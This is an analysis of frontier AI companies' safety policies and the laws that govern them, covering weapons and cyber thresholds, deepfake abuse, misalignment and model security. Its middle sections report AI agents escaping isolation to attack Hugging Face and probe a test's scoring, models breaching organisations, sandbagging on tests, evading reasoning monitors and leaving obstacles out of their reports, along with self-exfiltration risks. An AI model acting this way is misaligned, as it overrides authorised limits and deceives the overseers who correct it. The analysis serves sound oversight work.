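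The trial gives developers good reason not to rely on written tests alone. Models were already scoring well on biology questions in mid-2025, yet novices with access to them mostly failed at the lab work, which depends heavily on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. That summer, OpenAI was preparing stronger biological safeguards because its models were approaching the High capability level. Judging by the trial, those preparations were early, which is appropriate for a precaution.

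But the trial can't show that the thresholds are too low. So few people finished in either group that a moderate effect would have been easy to miss. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and later ones may be much better at spotting a beginner's mistakes. Finally, the trial used novices, so it didn't test whether a model could replace a leading specialist, which is what matters for CB-2.

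Tests can be more realistic in cybersecurity because a simulated network behaves much like a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models in "cyber ranges", which are practice networks where an attack harms nobody. One range requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over a company's network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three out of ten attempts.

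This supports thresholds that describe whole operations, because a model can be good at each skill and still fail to complete a 32-step attack. The order of the thresholds also makes some sense, since models that do well on individual tasks tend to get further in the range. But AISI's ranges had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one doesn't prove that a model could take over a network with best-practice protection, which was one of the catastrophic outcomes in Meta's 2025 policy.

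Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the range, came from Anthropic, whose voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic nevertheless released it only to selected organisations because of what it could do. A company can evidently act on a danger that its policy leaves out, but outsiders then cannot know in advance what it will do or when it will stop.

### Fraud, sexual images and other everyday abuse

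People harmed by the misuse of AI are more likely to lose money to a scammer or find a fake nude picture of themselves online than to encounter a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Developers generally deal with this everyday abuse in their usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models for fraud, for example, and OpenAI explicitly bans intimate content made without consent.

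If someone breaks a usage policy, the developer can refuse the request or close the account, but the policy doesn't normally set a level of ability at which the developer must hold back a model. If a new model wrote much more convincing scam letters than the last one, the developer could release it on schedule and rely on catching the scammers afterwards.

One reason for this division is that fraud is much older than AI, so it is hard to show that a model makes possible something that was previously impossible, as OpenAI's criteria require. Another is that a developer cannot easily recognise a scam in advance, because a letter asking a customer to confirm a payment may be honest. Some safety policies do cover everyday abuse. Cohere lists child sexual exploitation, and Meta's 2025 policy counted widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud among its catastrophic outcomes.

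Leaving fake sexual images out of safety policies is harder to defend. A developer can often recognise the harmful request, since a user has to supply a photograph of a real person and ask the model to undress them. The harm is also hard to undo, because a victim can't retrieve every copy once a picture has spread.

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, on a large scale to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then, after further protests, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations.

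xAI already had a usage policy that prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but a rule for users did little while the product carried out their requests. Its safety policy concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Nothing in it required xAI to test, before release, how easily people could use Grok to make such pictures. Blocking the edits after the outcry also showed that a technical safeguard had been available.

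EU legislators responded in July 2026 with an amendment to the AI Act that bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. It covers apps built for this purpose, and companies that offer general image generators must also take reasonable measures to prevent such use. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

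The ban applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model or whether the harm is "systemic", so it covers small companies that have never written a safety policy. The harm also doesn't have to affect thousands of people. For this kind of misuse, EU law now requires developers to build in protection before the product reaches people who would abuse it, which their safety policies mostly don't require.

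## Unintended behaviour: misalignment, loss of control and automated AI research

A model can cause serious harm that nobody intended. For example, a model told to get the best possible score on a test might break into a server to learn how the scoring works. Refusing requests and closing accounts, the usual safeguards against misuse, are little help here because there is no malicious customer. The developer has to find out what the model can do without supervision, what it tends to do, and how much damage it could cause with the access it has.

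### What each developer looks for

Google DeepMind has two thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", which roughly means planning the steps towards a goal, including steps such as avoiding notice. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), a model is at Level 1 if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The main safeguard at this level is software that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. At Level 2, the company can't rule this out even with that software running. Google DeepMind has not settled what should replace the software at Level 2, and it calls its approach to misalignment exploratory.

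OpenAI has no Tracked Category for deception or escape. The closest is AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI achieve a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The framework requires strong security controls at High. At Critical, it requires OpenAI to halt development, as it does for models that reach Critical for biological weapons.

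GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at High in this category. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes, the model had to work out why some of OpenAI's research experiments had failed in one test, and cut the time needed to train a small language model in another. The card also describes how a model that helps with research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Each change might look like ordinary work and pass human review, but together they could compromise the safety measures for later models. OpenAI's threshold measures only how useful research agents are, although the card shows that the company also worries about misaligned ones.

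OpenAI deals with escape and deception more directly in its Research Categories. One, long-range autonomy, is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Another, undermining safeguards, includes deceiving staff, colluding with the models that monitor it, and planting weaknesses in safety software. OpenAI defines this category by what models tend to do as well as what they can do, and intends to study those tendencies. But Research Categories have no thresholds, so a bad finding in one need not delay a release.

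Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI systems that depends partly on how people use them. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. A model that is below the threshold when used to summarise emails could therefore cross it once Anthropic lets it write its successor's training code.

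Anthropic sets a numerical threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold also applies if AI progresses twice as fast as it otherwise would, making two years of progress in one, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if developers normally triple both the computing power they use and what they get out of each unit every year, a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

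That threshold comes much later than OpenAI's High level. A model that doubled every researcher's output might not cross it, because, as Anthropic points out, doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. An early threshold gives a developer time to prepare, but crossing it doesn't mean that people have lost control of the research. With a late threshold, a model may have had months of opportunities to interfere before the policy triggers any measures. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding measures.

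Amazon's 2025 threshold is also set late, at the point where a model could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models. Microsoft's 2025 category of advanced autonomy is wider because it covers other expert-level tasks that a model completes alone. Both companies measure capability, so a less capable model that kept deleting its owner's files would be far below either threshold.

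xAI measures honesty instead. Its August 2025 policy made it a condition of deployment that a model lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that gives a model a reason to lie and compares its answer with what it says when it is under no pressure. The number makes the rule easy to check, but the limit is very loose, because a model that lied in 45% of cases would pass. Lying is also only one kind of unintended behaviour. A model can break out of a test environment without making a single false statement.

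Meta's 2025 policy had no category for harm that a model causes without a human attacker. The cybersecurity outcomes might have covered a model that broke into a network by itself, but Meta described the danger mainly in terms of what people with different levels of skill could do. Its 2026 revision adds loss of control, but the "substantially contribute" test fits a model acting alone less well than one helping a criminal.

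| Developer | Version | What the developer looks for | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Awareness of its situation and stealth; automated machine learning research | Ability |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Help with AI research; autonomy and undermined safeguards as Research Categories | Ability; tendencies only in Research Categories |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Potential for catastrophic sabotage; automated research | Ability, access and use; tendencies in Risk Reports |
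| xAI | August 2025 | Rate of lying on one test | Tendency |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Expert-level work done alone, including AI research | Ability |
| Amazon | 2025 | Full automation of AI research | Ability |
| Meta | 1.1, 2025 | No category | None |
| Meta | 2, 2026 | Loss of control | Contribution to a catastrophic outcome |

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of these thresholds describe ability, which is a reasonable place to start because a model that can't write a working cyberattack can't launch one by accident. Anthropic accepts that a developer's argument for safety may at first rely heavily on limits on what the model can do. As models improve, the developer can no longer rely on those limits and needs evidence that a model won't use its abilities in ways nobody asked for.

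This evidence is harder to get. Suppose a model does something destructive once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing this behaviour. If staff then give the model a million tasks a week, they should expect about 100 destructive actions in that time. A longer test would help, but real work also includes situations that no tester thought of.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods the company uses together. Staff run fixed tests for known faults, such as attacking systems outside the assigned task or hiding an obstacle from the user. They watch what models do during training and in ordinary use. They also have AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Fixed tests let OpenAI compare each model with the last, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

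That difference doesn't always make a model look better in tests. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests are therefore useful for ranking models but less reliable for estimating how often a model will misbehave in real use.

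A model's awareness that it is being tested could also distort measurements of its ability. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi's best reading of the data is a suspicion that the model recognised some tests and, in effect, held back, though the groups may have tested different skills. If he is right, a model could appear to be below a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks when it isn't, which would also weaken the safeguards against misuse.

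### Harm before release

Even with good thresholds, a developer that applies them only at release can miss harm that happens earlier. During training, a model may run code and use software tools. The developer then tests it, sometimes with safeguards switched off to see its full ability, and gives it to staff for their own work. A model that can reach other companies' systems can harm them at any of these stages.

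Amazon's 2025 commitment and xAI's limit on lying both concern deployment. Google DeepMind went further in September 2025 by extending its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced thresholds for machine learning research. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model. Its framework also covers significant agents that only its staff use, if they are much more capable than earlier ones.

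Anthropic covers some internal models in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A report must include an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. This always includes models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders can learn about models they would otherwise never hear of, but by then staff may have been using a model for weeks. The rule also covers only "internally deployed" models, which may not include one still in training.

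### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during an internal test of cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company ran the models with reduced safeguards to test the risks fully. The agents got past controls intended to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out.

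METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on August 26. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the agents were pursuing a goal that came from the test, by means nobody had approved. This resembles reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high reward in training without doing what its developer intended.

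The incident is limited evidence about released models because the model's safeguards had been reduced, and a version with its normal refusals might have behaved differently. But developers often have to remove safeguards to see what a model can do, so the most dangerous version of a model may never be released. A policy that applies only to released models would not cover that version.

The Preparedness Framework had no threshold that clearly required OpenAI to prevent the break-in. OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical in cybersecurity, so the rule on safeguards during development did not apply. The agents showed long-range autonomy and undermined OpenAI's safeguards, but both are Research Categories. The break-in also happened during the kind of capability test that OpenAI uses under the framework to decide whether a model is dangerous.

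OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, fits the July incident more closely. It counts a model evading its developer's controls as a form of loss of control. The framework mainly covers released models, but it covers internal ones "in some cases" if the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Its tiers are harder to apply to the incident. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained tasks with roughly the impact of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by software that monitors its reasoning. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model in July, so it is impossible to tell from the incident whether the model would have evaded a monitor.

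The same framework describes an incident response plan, under which staff judge how serious an event is, investigate it and decide whether the law requires a report. Such a plan helps only after someone has noticed the incident. In this case, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents.

### How other policies would have applied

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency, its models Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The misconfiguration suggests that human mistakes also contributed, although Infosecurity Magazine wrote in a headline that Claude had "escaped" testing.

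Neither of Anthropic's thresholds for unintended behaviour applies to these incidents. The misalignment threshold concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely, and these three breaches were far less serious. The voluntary policy has no cyber threshold either, but it requires Anthropic to describe its models' propensities and its monitoring in its Risk Reports. The incidents are clearly relevant to those reports, but no threshold required the company to stop testing.

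If the July break-in had happened at another company, the result would have depended on that company's policy. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, staff could have treated it as evidence of stealth, but the company's review of internal use covered machine learning research, and the break-in happened during a cyber test. Amazon's threshold concerns automating AI research, so an attack on a website would not have met it. The agents might well have passed xAI's honesty test. Meta's revised policy does at least mention loss of control.

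### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company says the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either tendency, so the decision depended on OpenAI's own judgement.

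Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. That model may have been much worse, and OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But the framework sets no limit on such behaviour, so outsiders can't use it to tell how often a model may mislead its users before OpenAI holds it back.

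GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. This is a step towards the reliable evasion in Tier 2, but falls short of it. Thezvi thinks OpenAI has no plan to fix the problem and expects this kind of monitoring to have little value soon. He accepts that, for now, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

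### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment". Its earlier monitoring focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules in the same post, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

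Despite the new controls, another incident occurred on September 20, when a model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Bloomberg reported in November that the company had resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

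OpenAI explained its approach stage by stage in its November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access. According to IT之家, OpenAI had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it couldn't rely on isolation alone. It has therefore built a system called Control Room, which can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

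Isolation is less practical once staff use a model for their own work, because they may let it use the internet, the messaging service Slack and the company's code. At this stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, on limits built into its systems, and on monitoring for problems such as data leaks. Infobae reports that OpenAI evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments before extending the model's internal use in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. After release, the company has to deal with misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

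These measures cover much of what a release-based policy would miss, but OpenAI has not yet put them into a new Preparedness Framework. On September 28, it said it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices, and on November 17 it still assessed GPT-6.2 under the old categories. Its rules on unintended behaviour are therefore spread across the 2025 framework, the legal framework and several posts. OpenAI has also arranged for four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

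The company has since proposed a way to set limits for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article dated December 1, reports on a post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what people could understand. They want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit. The main criterion for the first limit would be how well people can monitor the model.

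OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. This is a serious weakness, because two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do unsupervised. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other evaluations, but leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

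### Whether the July break-in met the legal definitions

The July break-in partly fits the definition of loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice. For a time, the agents acted against outsiders without anyone directing them to, but there is no sign that OpenAI tried to shut them down and failed. California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, says the incident showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

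The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, starting when they learn of the model's involvement. Such a breach can include a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights. If the break-in was serious enough, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office by about July 25. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act mainly regulates models on the EU market and that this model was unreleased, but the Code expects developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission could not yet have imposed a fine in July.

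The break-in matches two kinds of conduct listed in California's SB 53, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. It was far too small to count as a catastrophe, since nobody has reported any deaths or anything close to $1 billion in damage. But the law covers foreseeable risk, and a break-in like this one is evidence about what a more capable model might do, so a developer can't dismiss an incident just because it did little damage.

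Reporting under SB 53 depends on a separate definition of a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which did not happen here. An incident without injuries can still count if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit such deception.

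OpenAI's July test was meant to measure cyber capabilities, so that exclusion probably would not apply. It is less clear whether the agents used "deceptive techniques". Their unauthorised exchange of messages might count as concealment, but getting through a technical barrier doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. OpenAI could also reasonably argue that an attack on one platform did not demonstrate a greater risk of mass casualties, though its decision to pause training weakens that argument. If the incident qualified, California's reporting deadline was 15 days after OpenAI discovered it.

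SB 53's duty on internal use covers more than models that get around oversight, so a developer should also consider, for instance, an employee who uses an unreleased model to help make a weapon. On internal use, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework seems narrower than the law, because it covers only the risk that a model gets around oversight, and only in some cases. That scope probably included the July break-in, but it could leave out other harm from models that only OpenAI's staff can use.

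## Information security: protecting models from theft and tampering

A thief who runs stolen weights escapes the developer's monitoring and access limits, and can train the model further to weaken its refusals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) warns that weakening refusals this way is probably easy.

This is why companies treat security mainly as a safeguard, protecting each model according to how dangerous it would be in the wrong hands. This approach makes sense for theft but less for tampering. An intruder who secretly altered a model that thousands of banks use could do great damage even if the model was useless for making weapons and so had never reached a weapons threshold that would trigger stronger security.

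### RAND's five levels

Stealing a model is much cheaper than building one. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

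- SL1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets.
- SL3: organised cybercriminals, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers.

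The measures build on each other. At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and must follow strict approval rules for sensitive actions. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a low limit makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to take two terabytes, which would give security staff time to notice.

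RAND offers these measures as benchmarks, not as a standard for certifying companies. Its study covers only the theft, copying and imitation of weights. It does not cover the integrity of models or the secrecy of training data and source code, so a company could reach a high level on this scale and still be exposed to attacks on those.

### Where each company's promise falls

In version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), Google DeepMind recommends security of about RAND's SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate a research team's work. SL2 seems low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that level isn't meant to stop organised criminals or employees.

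Anthropic promises more than SL2 for a similar ability, but probably less than SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits it to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, without restating which attackers they should stop. Version 2.2 covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted state attacks. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, states that target the company specifically, and employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND includes insiders in SL3, so excluding these employees leaves Anthropic's standard somewhat below that level.

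Microsoft and xAI also describe the attackers they want to defend against. For a model with high-risk capabilities, Microsoft's 2025 framework calls for protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to SL3. In its August 2025 policy, xAI aimed to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That is also close to SL3, though it is unclear whether "non-state actor" includes xAI's own staff.

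The other three policies are hard to match to a security level. OpenAI requires strong security for models that reach High and lists the kinds of controls it expects, such as access management and layers of defence, but doesn't specify which attackers they must withstand. Amazon describes security measures against unauthorised access without setting a level. In its 2025 policy, Meta promised protection against hacking and theft, but for the most dangerous models it limited this to what was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording could mean anything from SL2 to SL4, depending on what Meta considers practicable.

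| Developer | Version | Attackers or standard | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026; attackers as defined in 2.2 | Most non-state attackers, but not employees with access to weights | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | RAND's levels, as recommendations | SL2 to SL4, depending on the threshold |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | SL3 |
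| xAI | August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | About SL3; insiders unclear |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Types of controls | Unclear |
| Amazon | 2025 | Measures against unauthorised access | Unclear |
| Meta | 1.1, 2025 | Protection against hacking and theft | Unclear |

The table compares the companies' promises, not their actual security. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run large cloud businesses and may protect their models better than their policies require, while a smaller company could promise SL3 and fail to reach it.

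### Why Anthropic stopped promising the higher level

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy required at least "ASL-4" security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. This standard would have protected the weights from state-level attackers, so it roughly matched SL4. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic recommended this level of protection for the whole industry but no longer committed to it itself. It also dropped its pledge to pause.

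Anthropic's recommendation in version 3.4 is still demanding: any developer whose model can help design novel biological weapons or automate AI research would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. The required strength would depend on which attackers remained outside a credible safety regime. If all the leading developers and their governments had joined one, they would not need to guard against theft by each other. Anthropic itself promises to keep its present protections and to fund research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers.

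Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It thought the strongest protections might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also worried that if careful developers slowed down to add protections, less careful ones would take the lead. A spy who can't get into Anthropic might also steal a similar model from a rival with weaker security, in which case Anthropic's extra spending would have done little to protect the public.

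GovAI largely accepts the argument about collective action and would rather have an honest policy than promises that a company won't keep. But it points out that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it, and now starts from a lower one, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. Version 2.2 had something similar, an expectation that ASL-3 security would occupy roughly 5–10% of Anthropic's employees, but version 3.4 has no such figure.

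RAND's remark about SL5 is weak support for dropping a promise of security comparable to SL4. Anthropic argues more convincingly that SL4 would be expensive and of limited use if rivals stayed at SL2. That argument is less convincing when Anthropic has the most capable model, because a thief couldn't steal an equally capable one from a rival. Anthropic partly allows for this by promising to delay development if it has a clear lead at its threshold for automated research.

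The timetable is also a problem. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its main goal for strengthening security across the company has a target date of July 1, 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time it has such a model. On these dates, though, it could still be working on its security improvements when it has a model that it recommends everyone protect at SL4.

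### Insiders, trade secrets and hidden changes

Most developers write mainly about outsiders who steal weights. They less consistently cover employees, training secrets, tampering, imitation and models that act as intruders.

Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that its main worry about weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that only a few employees would be able to steal a model. However, a single employee who stole the weights and put them online would let anyone with suitable computers use them, which is the outcome that worried Anthropic.

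Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the 2026 rewrite's attention to insiders. Anthropic now recommends that developers of models that can automate research guard against abuse by anyone in the company, including the chief executive. This is another recommendation for the industry, whereas Anthropic itself plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This might catch a thief early, but it doesn't stop an employee with privileged access from reaching the weights.

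Training secrets are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can't memorise terabytes of numbers but can remember a trick that makes training twice as efficient and describe it to a new employer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's five levels to such knowledge and recommends dividing it up so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, this could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work and travel. Many researchers would dislike these conditions, and some might leave for rivals and take the secrets with them.

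Anthropic's early plans for ASL-3 security covered training methods, using clearance levels and permissions for each role to control who could see them. But secrecy can make it harder for staff to check the company's safety claims. Anthropic used to promise to show completely unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In July 2026, it changed the promise to cover at least 200 employees, saying that some information was important for assessing risk but too sensitive to share so widely.

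Tampering has received less attention than theft, but Anthropic has made some progress on it. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its roadmap, describes attackers who might secretly modify a trained model to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own aims. In response, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. By October 2026 it was also signing all its internal token traffic, which had caught one harmless fault. The method should reveal whether someone swapped or altered the weights after training. It can't show that the original weights were sound, so a model would still pass the check if an attacker had corrupted its training data.

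A competitor can also imitate a model without breaking into anything, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. It can be hard to spot, since each request may be an ordinary question about chemistry or programming. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods of attack, and at SL3 it recommends limiting how often one set of login details can query a model. Attackers can respond by opening many accounts. Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its basic security standard in 2024, because the models concerned were not yet dangerous. Today's models are far more capable, but Version 3.4 mentions distillation only in its record of that change.

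Finally, a model might copy its own weights to an outside server. Some controls against human thieves, such as limits on outgoing data, would also help here. But a model that writes a company's code may have legitimate access to many systems and can look for weaknesses around the clock. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can escape an environment meant to isolate them. Anthropic counts AI systems among the insiders it intends to monitor, but version 3.4 of its policy contains no separate commitment to prevent a model from removing its own weights.

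### Models that anyone can download

For a developer that publishes its weights, the most important decision is whether to publish at all. Security protects the company's ability to make that choice until the weights are released. After that, as RAND notes, securing particular copies no longer has any value. The developer can't recall the model, monitor its use or make people install a corrected version.

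This leaves much less room for error in setting thresholds. A company that hosts its own model can strengthen a content filter after someone gets around it, but a company that releases the weights has to assume that users will remove the safeguards. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic doubted that a model with published weights could pass its tests for resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning can undo the protections. By that standard, it would be almost impossible to safely publish a model that gives substantial help with weapons.

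Open models also make other developers' protections against theft less valuable. If anyone can download a model that is just as good at planning cyberattacks, a criminal gains little by stealing a closed one. But open models don't reduce the danger from tampering. If a hospital relies on a model, an intruder who secretly changes the advice it gives could harm patients, even if the model is mediocre.

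### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice sets a more definite security goal than most company policies. Signatories must protect models with systemic risk throughout their life, and state which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code doesn't require a particular RAND level. It counts models that exfiltrate their own weights or commit sabotage as insider threats, and its measures include checking training data for signs of tampering.

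Anthropic has signed the Code, so it can't rely on the exclusions in version 2.2 of its own policy. The Code counts a senior engineer with access to the weights as an insider, even though Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover that person. Anthropic may well have stronger controls for such employees, but readers can't tell from its voluntary policy.

The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The argument is that stealing such a model would add little danger. This argument doesn't work well for tampering, for the same reason as in the hospital example, though the AI Act's general cybersecurity duty still applies.

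California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. Each developer sets its own standard, so fairly weak controls could comply. The law also doesn't specify whether a model that copies itself counts as an "internal party". Because the clause covers only weights, a developer could comply while leaving its training secrets poorly protected.

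The two systems also differ on what a company must report. Suppose a spy copied a model's weights, but nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone. Under the Code, this could be a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report within five days. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so California might not learn of the theft until someone had been hurt.

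Developers' published policies rarely contain enough detail for the public to judge their defences, but regulators can learn more. In 2026 the European Commission requested information on security practices, and it can fine developers that withhold information or mislead it. Most of the answers will remain confidential, which is reasonable because a detailed account of a company's defences would also help an attacker.

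### How much outsiders can check

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in 2024. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and someone then posted a copy online, so the leak didn't require a sophisticated attack on Meta's servers.

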